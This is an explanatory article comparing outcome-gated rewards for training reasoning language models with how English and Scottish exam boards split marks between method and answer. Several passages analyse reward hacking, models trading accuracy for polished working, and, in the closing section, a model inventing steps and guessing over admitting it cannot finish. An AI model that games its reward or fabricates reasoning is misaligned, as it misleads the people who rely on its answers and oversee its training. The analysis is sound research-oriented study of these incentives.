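# Grading reasoning only when the answer is right: what it rewards in students and in AI models

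## What it means to grade the process only after success

Outcome-gated grading gives credit for reasoning only if the final answer is correct. AI developers use it to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. A program checks whether the final answer is correct. Examiners in school mathematics often do the reverse, looking at the working when the answer is wrong to see whether the student still deserves some credit. Both practices address the same problem, which is that people and models sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning or the wrong one despite good reasoning.

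### Four scripts

A rectangular floor measures 3 metres by 6 metres, and tiles cost £7 per square metre. What do the tiles for the floor cost?

The floor has an area of 18 square metres, so the answer is £126. Suppose that four students hand in these scripts:

- Script A: 3 × 6 = 18, then 18 × 7 = 126. Answer: £126.
- Script B: Answer: £126, with nothing else on the page.
- Script C: 3 × 6 = 18, then 18 × 7 = 116. Answer: £116.
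- Script D: 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18, then 18 × 7 = 126. Answer: £126.

Student D made a real mistake by adding the four sides, which gives the distance around the floor instead of the area the tiles must cover. D still gets the right answer because a 3 by 6 rectangle has the same number for its area and its perimeter. The only other rectangle with whole-number sides that does this is the 4 by 4 square. For a floor of 3 metres by 5 metres, D's method would give 16 × 7 = £112, but the tiles would cost 15 × 7 = £105.

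The outcome is the final result, and the process is the written steps that lead to it. A grader can judge separately whether the outcome is right and whether the process is sound.

| | Sound process | Unsound process |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | Script A | Script D (unsound success) |
| **Wrong outcome** | Script C (sound failure) | D's method on the 3 by 5 floor |

Researchers who study language models use the same table. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives every response one yes-or-no label for its answer and another for its reasoning, and the reasoning gets a yes only if it is "logically accurate and complete". Script C fails that standard because 18 × 7 is not 116. A standard this strict leaves almost no sound failures, since flawless working on a clear question leads to the right answer. "Sound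 failure" therefore needs a looser definition, in which the method would have worked but the student slipped while carrying it out, and someone has to decide how large a slip to allow.

*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) calls a response with a correct answer and an incorrect process a "false positive". It reports process accuracy only among responses with correct answers, so the measure excludes responses with a correct process and a wrong answer.

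Script B is hard to classify because nothing on the page shows how the student got the answer. Student B may have done mentally exactly what A did, added the four sides, or copied the number from A. If the process is the written steps, B has none, and a grader who must fill in the table will put B beside D, as a right outcome without a sound process. This convention is workable, but it groups a script that is evidence of a misunderstanding with one that gives no evidence about understanding either way.

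Even when a script shows working, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) train models to reason about images and check that the last step a model writes agrees with the answer it reports. They caution that this agreement does not show that the model's internal reasoning matches what it wrote.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and the gate

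In machine learning, a reward is a number that tells a training algorithm how good a behaviour was. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward scores the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the tradeoff between them. Outcome rewards are reliable and hard to cheat if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Process rewards do, but they usually come from another trained model, which can be biased or badly calibrated. The model being trained can also learn to exploit the scoring model's errors to raise its measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

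An additive reward sums the separate scores for each answer, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), on answering questions about medical images, scores three things that could be added this way: the format of the response, the match between the final answer and the correct one, and the similarity between the model's reasoning and a reference solution. If a developer adds scores like these, a response with a wrong answer can still earn a good part of the total by resembling the reference.

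An outcome gate is a rule that counts the process score only when the outcome is correct. Li and colleagues use one, and explain that "partial reference matches cannot compensate for a wrong final answer". The process score still distinguishes correct answers with better reasoning from those with worse reasoning. The gate need not apply to the whole reward. Li and colleagues also give a small reward for correct formatting, even when the answer is wrong.

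A gate does not make the process score more accurate. The scoring rule in *StructReward* compares the result of each step with the results in a reference solution and ignores the words around them, so it takes little computation and is repeatable. On the tiling question, a comparison of this kind would find an 18 and then a 126 in script D, just as in script A. A student who priced a strip one metre wide at 3 × 7 = £21 and multiplied by six strips would have a good solution with no 18 in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation like this may receive incomplete credit. Failing to distinguish script D from script A is arguably worse for a gated scheme, because the process score is meant to catch unsound successes.

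### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the model as a policy, a rule that chooses what comes next based on the question and the text so far.

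In training by reward, a model repeatedly writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. The model doesn't need to be shown a worked solution. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried different approaches to mathematics and coding problems and received 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The checkers can be ordinary software. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists a program that matches answers, another that runs code and another that checks the format.

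The algorithm also needs a standard for what counts as a high score, because a score of 1 means much more on a question the model nearly always gets wrong than on one it always gets right. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict how much reward a half-written answer will earn. The second model is usually about as large as the first, so it takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek-AI point out that the prediction is also hard, because a reasoning model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

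Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and Li and colleagues used groups of eight.

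If two answers in a group of eight are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If six of the eight are right, each right answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. A right answer therefore moves the model more when right answers are rare.

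Under this formula, when all eight answers are right, an outcome reward gives them all the same score, so none differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues drop such flat groups from the update. A gated process score restores some differences. This is a large part of its appeal, because a model that is already good at a set of questions produces many groups of this kind. When all eight answers are wrong, the gate removes every process score and the group stays flat, apart from any points for format. An additive reward could still score the more promising failures above the hopeless ones.

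Dividing by the standard deviation also erases the size of the differences. Suppose all eight answers are right, and after the process score four have a total of 0.9 and four have 0.8. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group where four right answers score 1 and four wrong ones score 0. So a process grader's slight preference can push the model as hard as the difference between right and wrong.

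A positive advantage means only that an answer scored above its group's average. *CoRPO* (2025) gives an example in which GRPO assigns a positive advantage to a failed attempt at comparing two solutions to a Python problem. This can happen whenever wrong answers can differ in score. For instance, an attempt that scores −2 in a group averaging −3 has a positive advantage. It cannot happen when the reward is 1 or 0, or when a gate gives every wrong answer the same lowest score, because a wrong answer then never scores above the mean. It can happen under an additive reward, so training may reinforce a wrong answer whose working looks good.

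Basic GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer like script D scores well, the algorithm makes adding up the sides more probable, along with the correct multiplication by 7. *DeepSeekMath* also reports trying a version that scores each step, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it.

Answer-only training may weed out D's method anyway. Over a varied set of floors, adding the sides usually gives the wrong cost, so the method should lose to multiplication. More generally, if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, soundly reasoned answers will on average score above the group mean, and GRPO will favour them without grading the steps. The title of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* expresses this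 optimistic view. It seems right, but the pressure towards sound reasoning is only as strong as the gap in success rates, and on some questions bad reasoning often succeeds.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) shows that a model can become very good at getting correct answers while most of its reasoning stays unsound. The experiment used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on logic problems, with a reward of 1.0 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for the format alone and nothing otherwise. On the hard problems, correct answers rose from 46.0% to 91.31%, while the score for sound reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 21.97%. This was one small model on one kind of problem, so the exact gap may differ for other models or problems.

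### Rescuing wrong answers and ranking right ones

Examiners mostly worry about the opposite case, in which the answer is wrong but some of the working may be right. Pearson Edexcel's *Mark Scheme (Results)* (2025) for GCSE mathematics, which students in England usually sit at 16, instructs examiners who find a wrong answer to "always check the working in the body of the script". Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics National 5* (2026) requires markers to keep marking after an error. The Standards and Testing Agency's *Key stage 2 mathematics test mark schemes* (2026), for the end of primary school in England, allow method marks on some questions even if the answer is missing or incorrect. Under all three, a wrong answer is a reason to read the working, though boards differ in how far they also check the working behind a right answer.

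Under an outcome gate, reasoning counts toward the score only when the answer is right. Many examiners read the working to give partial credit for wrong answers, while a developer who uses a gate has the working scored to rank right ones. Script C has a good method but an arithmetic error, so its method would earn credit from those examiners but none under the gate. A gated process score is supposed to mark down Script D, which has the right answer but a mistake in its working, provided that the scorer can recognize the mistake.

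Some of this difference comes from what the scores are for. An examiner wants to know what a student can do, and one multiplication slip is poor evidence that the student cannot find the price of a floor. If the examiner is too generous, the student gets a mark or two more than the script deserved. A training reward, however, changes the model. If the reward is additive and the process scorer gives high scores to persuasive nonsense, training produces more of it, including on questions where the answer is wrong. A gate limits that damage to responses with correct answers, but it also denies the model credit for sound work on problems it cannot yet finish, which are often the ones where it has most to learn.

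## How examination boards divide marks between method and answer

Examiners can credit sound working behind a wrong answer because the mark scheme divides each question's marks in advance, giving some for steps and others for values. A letter beside each mark shows how a student earns it.

### The marking codes

Two English boards, AQA and Pearson Edexcel, use nearly the same letters to label marks in GCSE mathematics. The definitions below are based on AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2H Higher Tier Paper 2 Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) and Pearson Edexcel's scheme for summer 2025.

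| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| M | method mark | The student uses a correct method, or part of one, that could lead to the right answer |
| A | accuracy mark | The student gets a correct value from a correct method, which the examiner may assume if no method is visible |
| B | independent mark | The student gives a correct value or statement and need not show a method |
| dep | dependent | The mark is available only if the student has earned an earlier one |
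| ft | follow-through | The student works correctly from a wrong value in an earlier step |
| SC | special case | The student makes a common misinterpretation that has some mathematical worth |
| isw | ignore subsequent working | The examiner disregards what the student writes after the right answer |

The number after a letter is the number of marks, so M1A0 means a student earned one method mark and missed the accuracy mark. Pearson Edexcel also uses P for a correct process in a problem-solving question and C for a correct written statement.

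Andrew Taylor, who heads the mathematics curriculum team at AQA, explains in a training video that a method earns credit if it could lead to a valid solution, however inefficient it is. A student who multiplies by repeated addition and loses count can still earn method marks. AQA also often gives the first mark for the first step, so that a student who gets no further still earns something. But near the end of a question, if anyone who manages the last step of the method will also get the answer, Taylor may give one mark for the two together, because separate marks would exaggerate the gap between students who can do that step and those who can't.

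Examiners award the accuracy mark for a correct answer only if the method is right or they have no reason to think it is wrong. This is roughly the reverse of an outcome gate, which counts the reasoning only if the answer is right.

AQA defines the B mark as independent of method, so a student can earn it without showing a method, but examiners may still refuse it if the student used a wrong one. One question on the June 2024 paper asked for a probability based on repeated coin flips. The best estimate was 52/200, from the largest number of flips. A student who wrongly added several sets of results together could get 130/500. Both fractions equal 0.26, but AQA told examiners to refuse the mark for 130/500.

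Follow-through marks let a student who makes a mistake still earn later marks. In another question on that paper, students had to choose six numbers for a spinner and then give a probability. The correct answers were 5, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 2/6. A student who writes 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7 loses the accuracy mark for the list but gets the follow-through mark for answering 4/6, which is the share of 5s on that spinner. A student who writes 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9 and answers 2/6 doesn't get the follow-through mark, even though 2/6 is the official answer, because it doesn't follow from a list with a single 5. Pearson Edexcel's examiners may award follow-through marks without seeing working if the calculation has one stage, because they can check it themselves. For anything longer, they must see the working, even if there seems to be only one way to reach the answer.

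A special case usually gives a mark or two to an attempt that would otherwise score nothing. In a question on the same AQA paper, the right method is to divide 2,200,000 by 0.88, which gives 2,500,000, or 2.5 × 10⁶ in standard form. Some students instead multiply by 1.12, get 2,464,000 and round it to 2.5 × 10⁶. They reach the right answer by a wrong method, and AQA gives them 1 mark out of 3, for converting a number to standard form.

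Scottish schemes do not use the letters. Each mark has a numbered bullet, a general statement of what it is for and a typical line of working. Follow-through is so routine that it has its own symbol, a combined cross and tick, in *Mathematics Marking Guidance* (2024), which the former Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA) wrote for tests marked in schools.

### Two rules for a correct answer without working

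The English and Scottish approaches differ most when a student writes the right answer and nothing else. AQA generally gives full marks, with two exceptions. If the question tells students to show working, those who show none usually get no marks. Examiners must also penalize an answer that clearly came from incorrect working, but if there is any doubt, they give the student the benefit of the doubt.

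Qualifications Scotland's *2026 Mathematics National 5 Paper 2 Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2026) give no marks for a correct answer without working unless the instructions for that question make an exception. National 5, a qualification Scottish students usually take at about 16, had 34,846 entries in mathematics in 2025, according to SQA's *Course report 2025 National 5 Mathematics* (2025).

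The 2026 instructions for this paper include 13 notes on how to mark a correct answer given without working. Ten award 0, one awards 1 mark out of 3, and two award full marks. The 13 parts carry 42 marks in total. A candidate who wrote only the correct answers would score 7, since the other 35 marks require visible working. Under AQA's general principle, the same candidate would score 42, minus the marks for any questions that asked for working.

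Both exceptions with full marks are for direct calculations, a repeated percentage decrease and the volume of a sphere. In such questions, a right answer is good evidence that the candidate knew what to do. The questions with zero marks include ones on simultaneous equations and the quadratic formula, where a candidate with a calculator could find the answer by trial and error. Qualifications Scotland also gives 0 for trial and error, even if the candidate writes out every trial.

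### Marking scripts A to D

Suppose the question about tiling a 3 by 6 metre floor doesn't tell students to show working, and carries one method mark for 3 × 6, one dependent method mark for multiplying by 7, and one accuracy mark for 126.

| Script | What the student wrote | AQA's rule | Scottish rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 6 = 18, 18 × 7 = 126 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 126 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 × 6 = 18, 18 × 7 = 116 | 2 | 2 |
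| D | 3 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 18, 18 × 7 = 126 | 0 | 0 |

Script A earns each mark in turn under either rule. Script B gets all 3 from AQA, because the examiner assumes a correct method. A Scottish marker gives B nothing unless the question's setter has written an exception, in which case B gets 3. The setter might well have written one here, because a tiling question is similar to the percentage and sphere questions.

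Script C earns the method mark for 3 × 6 and the dependent mark for 18 × 7, then loses the accuracy mark for 116. Both boards treat this as a small slip. Qualifications Scotland's example of a trivial error is 6 × 6 = 12, which loses the candidate one mark. Script C earns its marks only because it shows the working, since 116 alone would get 0 from either board.

Script D misses the first method mark because adding the sides doesn't give an area. It can't earn the dependent mark without the first one, and it can't earn the accuracy mark, even though 126 is correct, because the number plainly came from a wrong method. A real Scottish question was marked the same way. Candidates had to find an angle in a triangle with sides 18, 25 and 34, and the correct method gives about 103 degrees. Subtracting the three lengths from 180 also gives 103, though subtracting lengths from degrees makes no sense.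 SQA's *2024 Mathematics National 5 Paper 2 Question Paper Finalised Marking Instructions* (2024) put "BEWARE" beside this calculation and give it 0 out of 3.

However, D's zero is less certain than the table suggests, because it relies on the word "dependent". Qualifications Scotland's markers keep marking after an error and award later marks if the remaining work is about as difficult as it should have been. D's remaining work is 18 × 7, the same as A's. If the mark for multiplying by 7 did not depend on an earlier mark, a marker could follow the wrong area through and give D 2 out of 3. Similarly, in the 2026 paper, a candidate who uses the wrong percentage in the depreciation question but does everything else correctly gets 3 out of 4.

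Pearson Edexcel shows the same choice with punctuation. If its scheme printed the second step as “18” × 7, the inverted commas would mean that the 18 had to come from a correct method, so D would get nothing for it. If the scheme printed [area] × 7, the square brackets would mean that any number the student believed to be the area was accepted. D could then claim a mark, but the board's general guidance is to give 0 when a right answer clearly comes from incorrect working. Notes on a particular question override the general guidance, so an examiner could argue either way and would have to send the script to a team leader. A student who used D's method on the 3 by 5 metre floor would write 16 × 7 = 112 and get the mark for [area] × 7, because 112 is wrong and the guidance on right answers would not apply.

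The examiner also has to judge how much of the method the student has shown. Suppose D had left out the first line and written only 18 × 7 = 126. An AQA examiner would have no proof of a wrong method and would award all 3 marks. A Scottish marker would have to decide whether an unexplained 18 is enough evidence of 3 × 6. So under AQA's rule D loses 3 marks by showing the method, while B, who may have used the same method mentally, loses none.

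Mark schemes can't settle all such cases beforehand. Taylor describes senior examiners spending days after an examination reading students' solutions and adding to the scheme. For some questions he prefers a general statement of what each mark is for, and trusts the examiner to apply it. But AQA has hundreds of examiners and, by his figure, 200,000 scripts. He concedes that examiners sometimes have to refuse credit for work that seems to deserve some, because the scheme doesn't cover it.

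### Rules that block gaming

Partial credit gives students a reason to write down everything that might be right, if nothing they write can lose them marks. The boards have several rules to prevent this.

When a student writes out two methods, Pearson Edexcel's examiners mark the one that leads to the answer on the answer line. If the line is empty, they mark both and award the lower score. On the 3 by 5 metre floor, a student who can't decide between area and perimeter might write out both calculations, get £105 (right) and £112 (wrong), and leave the answer line empty. That student scores 0. If examiners marked the better attempt, the student would get 3 out of 3 without having chosen between area and perimeter, which is the one thing the question tests.

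Qualifications Scotland is more forgiving to candidates who change their approach. When a candidate makes several attempts with the same strategy and doesn't pick one, the lowest mark counts. When the attempts use different valid strategies, the marker finds the lowest mark for each strategy and awards the highest of these. In the board's example, a candidate's two attempts with one strategy are worth 3 and 4 marks, and two attempts with another are worth 1 and 5. The lowest marks are 3 and 1, so the candidate gets 3, compared with 5 if the best attempt counted.

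AQA's examiners mark every attempt, and a student loses marks if one of them contains a wrong method or answer. But on many questions the board awards the first method mark for correct work "even if this is seen amongst multiple attempts". A student with three ideas can write down all three and get that mark for the correct one. This loophole seems tolerable, since it's usually worth only one mark and closing it would punish honest students who started badly and tried again.

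Students can lose marks for adding a wrong answer to the correct ones. One question in AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1H Higher Tier Paper 1 Non-Calculator Mark scheme* (2024) has two correct angles, 101.31 and 281.31 degrees. A student who gives both but adds −78.69 loses the accuracy mark. The 2026 Scottish paper has a similar question, with answers of about 11 and 191 degrees, and a candidate who also lists 169 gets 2 out of 3. Without this rule, a candidate who vaguely remembered that the second angle involved 180 or 360 could list 11, 169, 191 and 349 and be sure of including both correct answers. For the same reason, AQA's mark scheme counts a row of boxes with two ticks as wrong.

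Students can lose a mark by contradicting a correct answer in their working. In one Pearson Edexcel question, the answer is 28 banknotes of £10, worth £280. Students who find 28 but write 280 on the answer line keep both process marks but lose the accuracy mark. If examiners gave accuracy marks for the right number anywhere in the working, students could earn them without recognizing that number as the answer.

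The boards also try not to punish harmless tidying up. Pearson Edexcel's examiners ignore wrong cancelling of a fraction if the uncancelled fraction would have earned full marks, but they don't ignore a wrong simplification in algebra. Later work can also change how examiners judge earlier work. When AQA asked students in November 2024 to square 1.5, a student who wrote 2.25 and then divided by 100 kept the method mark but lost the accuracy mark. A student who wrote 2.25 and then multiplied by 1.5 again lost both, because that cubes 1.5 instead of squaring it.

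A student who copies a number wrongly but does everything else properly has shown most of what the question tests. If AQA's examiners believe the misreading is genuine, they deduct only accuracy or B marks, and at most 2 of them. So a student who read the floor as 3 by 8 metres and answered £168 would get 2 marks out of 3.

A misreading can make a question easier. A student who couldn't multiply decimals could "misread" 3.25 as 3 and earn the method marks for a calculation meant for younger children. Pearson Edexcel therefore allows method marks only if the misreading hasn't simplified the question, and has examiners send suspected cases to review. In Scotland, a candidate who makes a copying error loses the next process mark, and the remaining work must be about as hard as the original. The board's example is a candidate who copies x² − 4x + 3 = 0 as x − 4x + 3 = 0, which turns a quadratic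 equation into one that takes a single line to solve. That candidate also loses the mark for solving it. Another candidate who makes the same slip but goes on to factorize the quadratic gets full marks, because the next line shows which equation the candidate meant.

Some questions ask whether a claim is true, so a student who guesses has an even chance of being right. On a Pearson Edexcel question about the cost of a car, students get no marks for the correct decision unless they show working that supports it.

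### How often students show working and what it earns them

After each examination, the boards publish reports on how students did, which often comment on working but give few counts. In AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/1F Paper 1 (Non-calculator) Foundation Report on the examination* (2025), examiners noted on two questions that students who showed working scored better than those who didn't. In one of their examples, a student writes 2(16 + 3 × 4) = 2 × 16 + 12 = 44. The right answer is 56, but the first expression shows that the student substituted correctly. A student who makes the same mistake with the brackets but writes only 2 × 16 + 12 = 44 scores less.

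On a November 2024 question about the price of a scarf, many students made arithmetic errors, particularly in the division. AQA's *Report on the examination* (2025) records that those who had shown a fully correct method could still get three marks. Showing working earned no extra marks for students who got the right price, unless the question asked for it.

Students "did not always show working when instructed to do so", according to AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/3F Paper 3 (calculator) Foundation Report on the Examination* (2025). On one question in that paper, examiners accepted 11 × 24 = 264 + 500 = 764, which is false as written because 11 × 24 isn't 764. But on a question about Pythagoras' theorem, students who ran two steps together in one chain of equals signs lost the final accuracy mark. AQA's *GCSE Mathematics 8300/2F Paper 2 (Calculator) Foundation Report on the Examination* (2025)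 describes students whose working was fully correct but who then made the wrong decision.

None of this shows how many marks a given student would gain by writing more down, because students who are better at mathematics may write more and would have scored better anyway.

The best recent count of what students write has the same limitation. In *How do candidates annotate items in paper-based maths and science exams?*, Williamson (2025) used software to search scanned GCSE scripts from June 2019 for annotations, meaning anything candidates wrote or drew outside the official spaces for answers and working. The sample covered 47 questions and 1,000 candidates from each tier of mathematics and combined science. The software found annotations in 40% of cases, ranging from 8% on a multiple-choice chemistry question to 93% on a mathematics question about the perimeter of a compound shape.

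Candidates with higher grades generally annotated more. Nine questions appeared on both the easier Foundation papers and the harder Higher papers, and Higher candidates annotated eight of them more often. The largest gap was on a mathematics question, where the rates were about 35% for Foundation and 56% for Higher. Williamson didn't test whether annotations helped candidates answer correctly or earned them any marks. The 40% also excludes working in the space meant for it, so it isn't the share of students who show working. Still, candidates put a good deal of their reasoning in the margins, beside the question or on the diagram, even when the paper has a space for working, so an examiner who looked only in that space would miss some of it.

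Computer tests make this harder. Williamson cites earlier comparisons in which students showed less working on screen than on paper. In one, by Hughes and colleagues in 2011, switching to a screen affected stronger students more on questions that needed working or diagrams, perhaps because they could no longer jot things down as usual. A computer also normally gives a wrong answer no marks, according to *Partial Credit in Mathematics Exams*, a pilot study with Scottish students about to take their Higher examinations (the level above National 5). The study tried to replace method marks by breaking questions into steps the computer could mark separately. It compared tests with no steps, compulsory steps and optional steps against the partial credit the same students would have earned on paper.

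Steps of this kind can help a student like C, who would enter 18 for the area and get credit for it before going wrong. They would also give D credit for entering 18, since the computer checks only the number and not the calculation that produced it. Labelling the box "area" also gives away which quantity D needs to work out, and identifying that quantity is most of what the method marks on this question are for.

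## Calculating what a grading scheme pays for

Exam boards can add to a mark scheme after seeing what students wrote. A training reward is a formula that software applies to thousands of answers nobody reads, so a developer has more reason to work out beforehand what the formula rewards. A short calculation shows that an outcome gate solves fewer problems than its description suggests.

### Two formulas

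Let p be the chance that the outcome is correct, P the process score from 0 to 1, and a the weight on the outcome. A correct outcome with perfect working scores 1. The expected rewards are:

additive reward = ap + (1 − a)P

gated reward = p(a + (1 − a)P)

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, a 2026 paper on keeping responses short, points out that multiplying by the outcome is the same as gating on it when the outcome is either right or wrong.

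The gated formula makes the simplifying assumption that the process score is independent of the outcome. If right answers tend to have better working than wrong ones, P should be the average process score among right answers, since only those scores count.

Differentiating each formula gives the payment for a small improvement, per unit of p or P:

| | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of a correct outcome (p) | a | a + (1 − a)P |
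| Better process (P) | 1 − a | (1 − a)p |

If a = 0.6 and a model raises its process score by 0.1, the additive reward goes up by 0.04 on every question. The gated reward goes up by 0.036 on a question the model gets right 90% of the time, but by only 0.002 on one it gets right 5% of the time. So gating rewards good reasoning least on the hardest questions, where good reasoning is probably most needed.

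Good reasoning also leads to right answers, which the gated scheme rewards. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to write code, reports a statistically significant association between the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the program. Suppose that on the hard question better reasoning raises P from 0.5 to 0.6 and p from 0.05 to 0.07. The gated reward then rises from 0.040 to about 0.059. About 0.017 of that gain comes from the extra right answers and 0.002 from the process score. So on hard questions, a gated reward is nearly the same as a reward for the answer alone.

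### Scores for the four scripts

In the tiling question, script A is fully correct, B gives only the right answer, C has the right method with a slip in the multiplication, and D reaches the right answer by adding up the sides. The process score is the share of the two method marks that each script visibly earns, and a stays at 0.6.

| Script | Outcome | P | Additive reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
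| A | Right | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | Right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | Wrong | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| D | Right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The gate changes only C's score. D gets 0.6 with or without it, even though this judge has spotted the mistake. A weaker judge that compared only the results of the steps would give D a score of 1.0.

Under AQA's rules, C gets 2 marks out of 3 and D gets none. An additive reward puts C above D only if a is below 0.5, and a gated reward never does. To make D earn less, a developer has to lower a, and its value differs a good deal between published schemes. *H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) uses a gated reward to train models on multi-part mathematics problems. A judge rates the process from 1 to 5, and a right answer earns 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, rating ÷ 4). The lowest rating is 1, so D would get at least 0.7. Fan and colleagues give the outcome and the process equal weight. In their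 scheme for reasoning about images, Li and colleagues give 0.25 for a right answer and up to 0.75 for the process, plus small additions for format and consistency.

Two other schemes set a to zero. *HaPRL* (2026), which trains a model to find details in images by cropping them, multiplies the outcome by the process score. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives a right answer only its process score. Under both schemes D earns 0, but so does any right answer whose working the judge fails to understand.

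### Trading accuracy for polish

A low weight on the outcome can also reward a model for becoming less accurate. Suppose a model starts with accuracy p = 0.5 and process score P = 0.5, and can raise P to 1 by writing in a way that lowers its accuracy, perhaps by focusing on presentation. How much accuracy could it lose and still score higher overall?

With a = 0.6, the gated reward starts at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. After the change it equals p, so the change raises the reward as long as p stays above 0.40. The additive reward starts at 0.50 and becomes 0.6p + 0.4, so the change raises it as long as p stays above about 0.17. The gate leaves much less room for this trade, but a model can still give up one in five of its right answers for perfect working without lowering its reward.

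| Gated scheme | Weight a | Lowest reward for a right answer | p at which the trade breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Fan and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| *HaPRL* and *SCOPE-RL* | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The table leaves out points for format and consistency, and assumes that every process score except Tu and colleagues' can fall to 0. D earns less further down the table, but giving up accuracy also loses fewer points. No choice of a both keeps D's score low and keeps the penalty for lost accuracy high. A better judge helps with the first, but helps with the second only if it also doesn't reward polish.

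Unlike an additive reward, the gate guarantees that a model can't score well without right answers. Under an additive reward with a = 0.6, a model with 60% accuracy and a process score of zero earns 0.36. It would earn 0.4 if it gave up on right answers and got perfect process scores instead. With equal weights, even raising P from 0.5 to 1 would offset losing every right answer from a starting accuracy of 50%. When Fan and colleagues added the two scores with equal weights, the process score rose almost to its maximum while coding performance stagnated.

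### What GRPO does with the scores

GRPO rescales the scores within each group before the model trains on them, and this can change which differences in these expected rewards matter most.

On a hard question, two of eight answers might be right. With a = 0.6, the right answer with perfect working scores 1.0, the right answer with a process score of 0.5 scores 0.8, and the six wrong answers score 0. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.393, so the advantages are about +1.97, +1.46 and −0.57. Training makes both right answers more probable, and it raises the better one somewhat more.

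On an easy question, all eight answers might be right, with six scoring 1.0 and two scoring 0.8. The mean is then 0.95 and the standard deviation about 0.087, so the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73. An answer scoring 0.8 got +1.46 on the hard question but gets −1.73 here. Training therefore pushes down a correct answer with slightly worse reasoning three times as hard as it pushed down a wrong answer on the hard question.

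Dividing by the standard deviation causes this reversal of priorities. Without it, the answers that scored 0.8 on the easy question would get −0.15 and the wrong answers on the hard question −0.225. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for related reasons. For rewards of 1 or 0, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives each small improvement in the success rate p a weight of 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, so the easiest and hardest questions count for more than those in between.

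A strong push towards better reasoning on easy questions may be what the developer wants if the judge is reliable, but a judge's ratings are noisy. Under Tu and colleagues' formula, a right answer rated 3 scores 0.9 and one rated 4 scores 1.0. If seven right answers get a 4 and the eighth gets a 3, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65. A single wrong answer among seven equally good right ones would get the same advantage, so a one-point error in the judge's rating can penalize a right answer as heavily as a wrong one.

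*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise concludes, for rewards in general, that the division is useful when rewards are reliable and harmful when they are noisy and close together. Removing it improved results with noisy, fine-grained rewards and made little difference on mathematics problems with rewards of 1 or 0. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the noise in each update, and this limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The variance in the easy group above is about a twentieth of that in the hard group, so the easy group's limit would be about 20 times as high, other things being equal.

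Group size also matters. Tu and colleagues used groups of two, for which the formula gives +1 to the higher score and −1 to the lower, however small the difference. Any weight a between 0 and 1 then has the same effect, because changing it alters the size of the gaps but not the order of the scores. They report accuracy about three points higher with a = 0.6 than with 0.5 or 0.7. If they normalized in the usual way, that difference is more likely to be chance than a sign that 0.6 is the right weight.

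### Behaviour the formulas predict

The first prediction is that a model will guess when it can't solve a problem. Suppose its work so far merits a process score of 0.8. It could stop there and say that it can't finish, or it could invent the remaining steps, which would lower the process score to 0.3 but give it a 25% chance of the right answer. With a = 0.6, admitting failure earns 0 under the gate and guessing earns 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18. Under an additive reward, admitting failure earns 0.32 and guessing 0.27. Rewarding the answer alone also favours guessing. The gate leaves that incentive in place and removes the credit for honest partial work that could have outweighed it.

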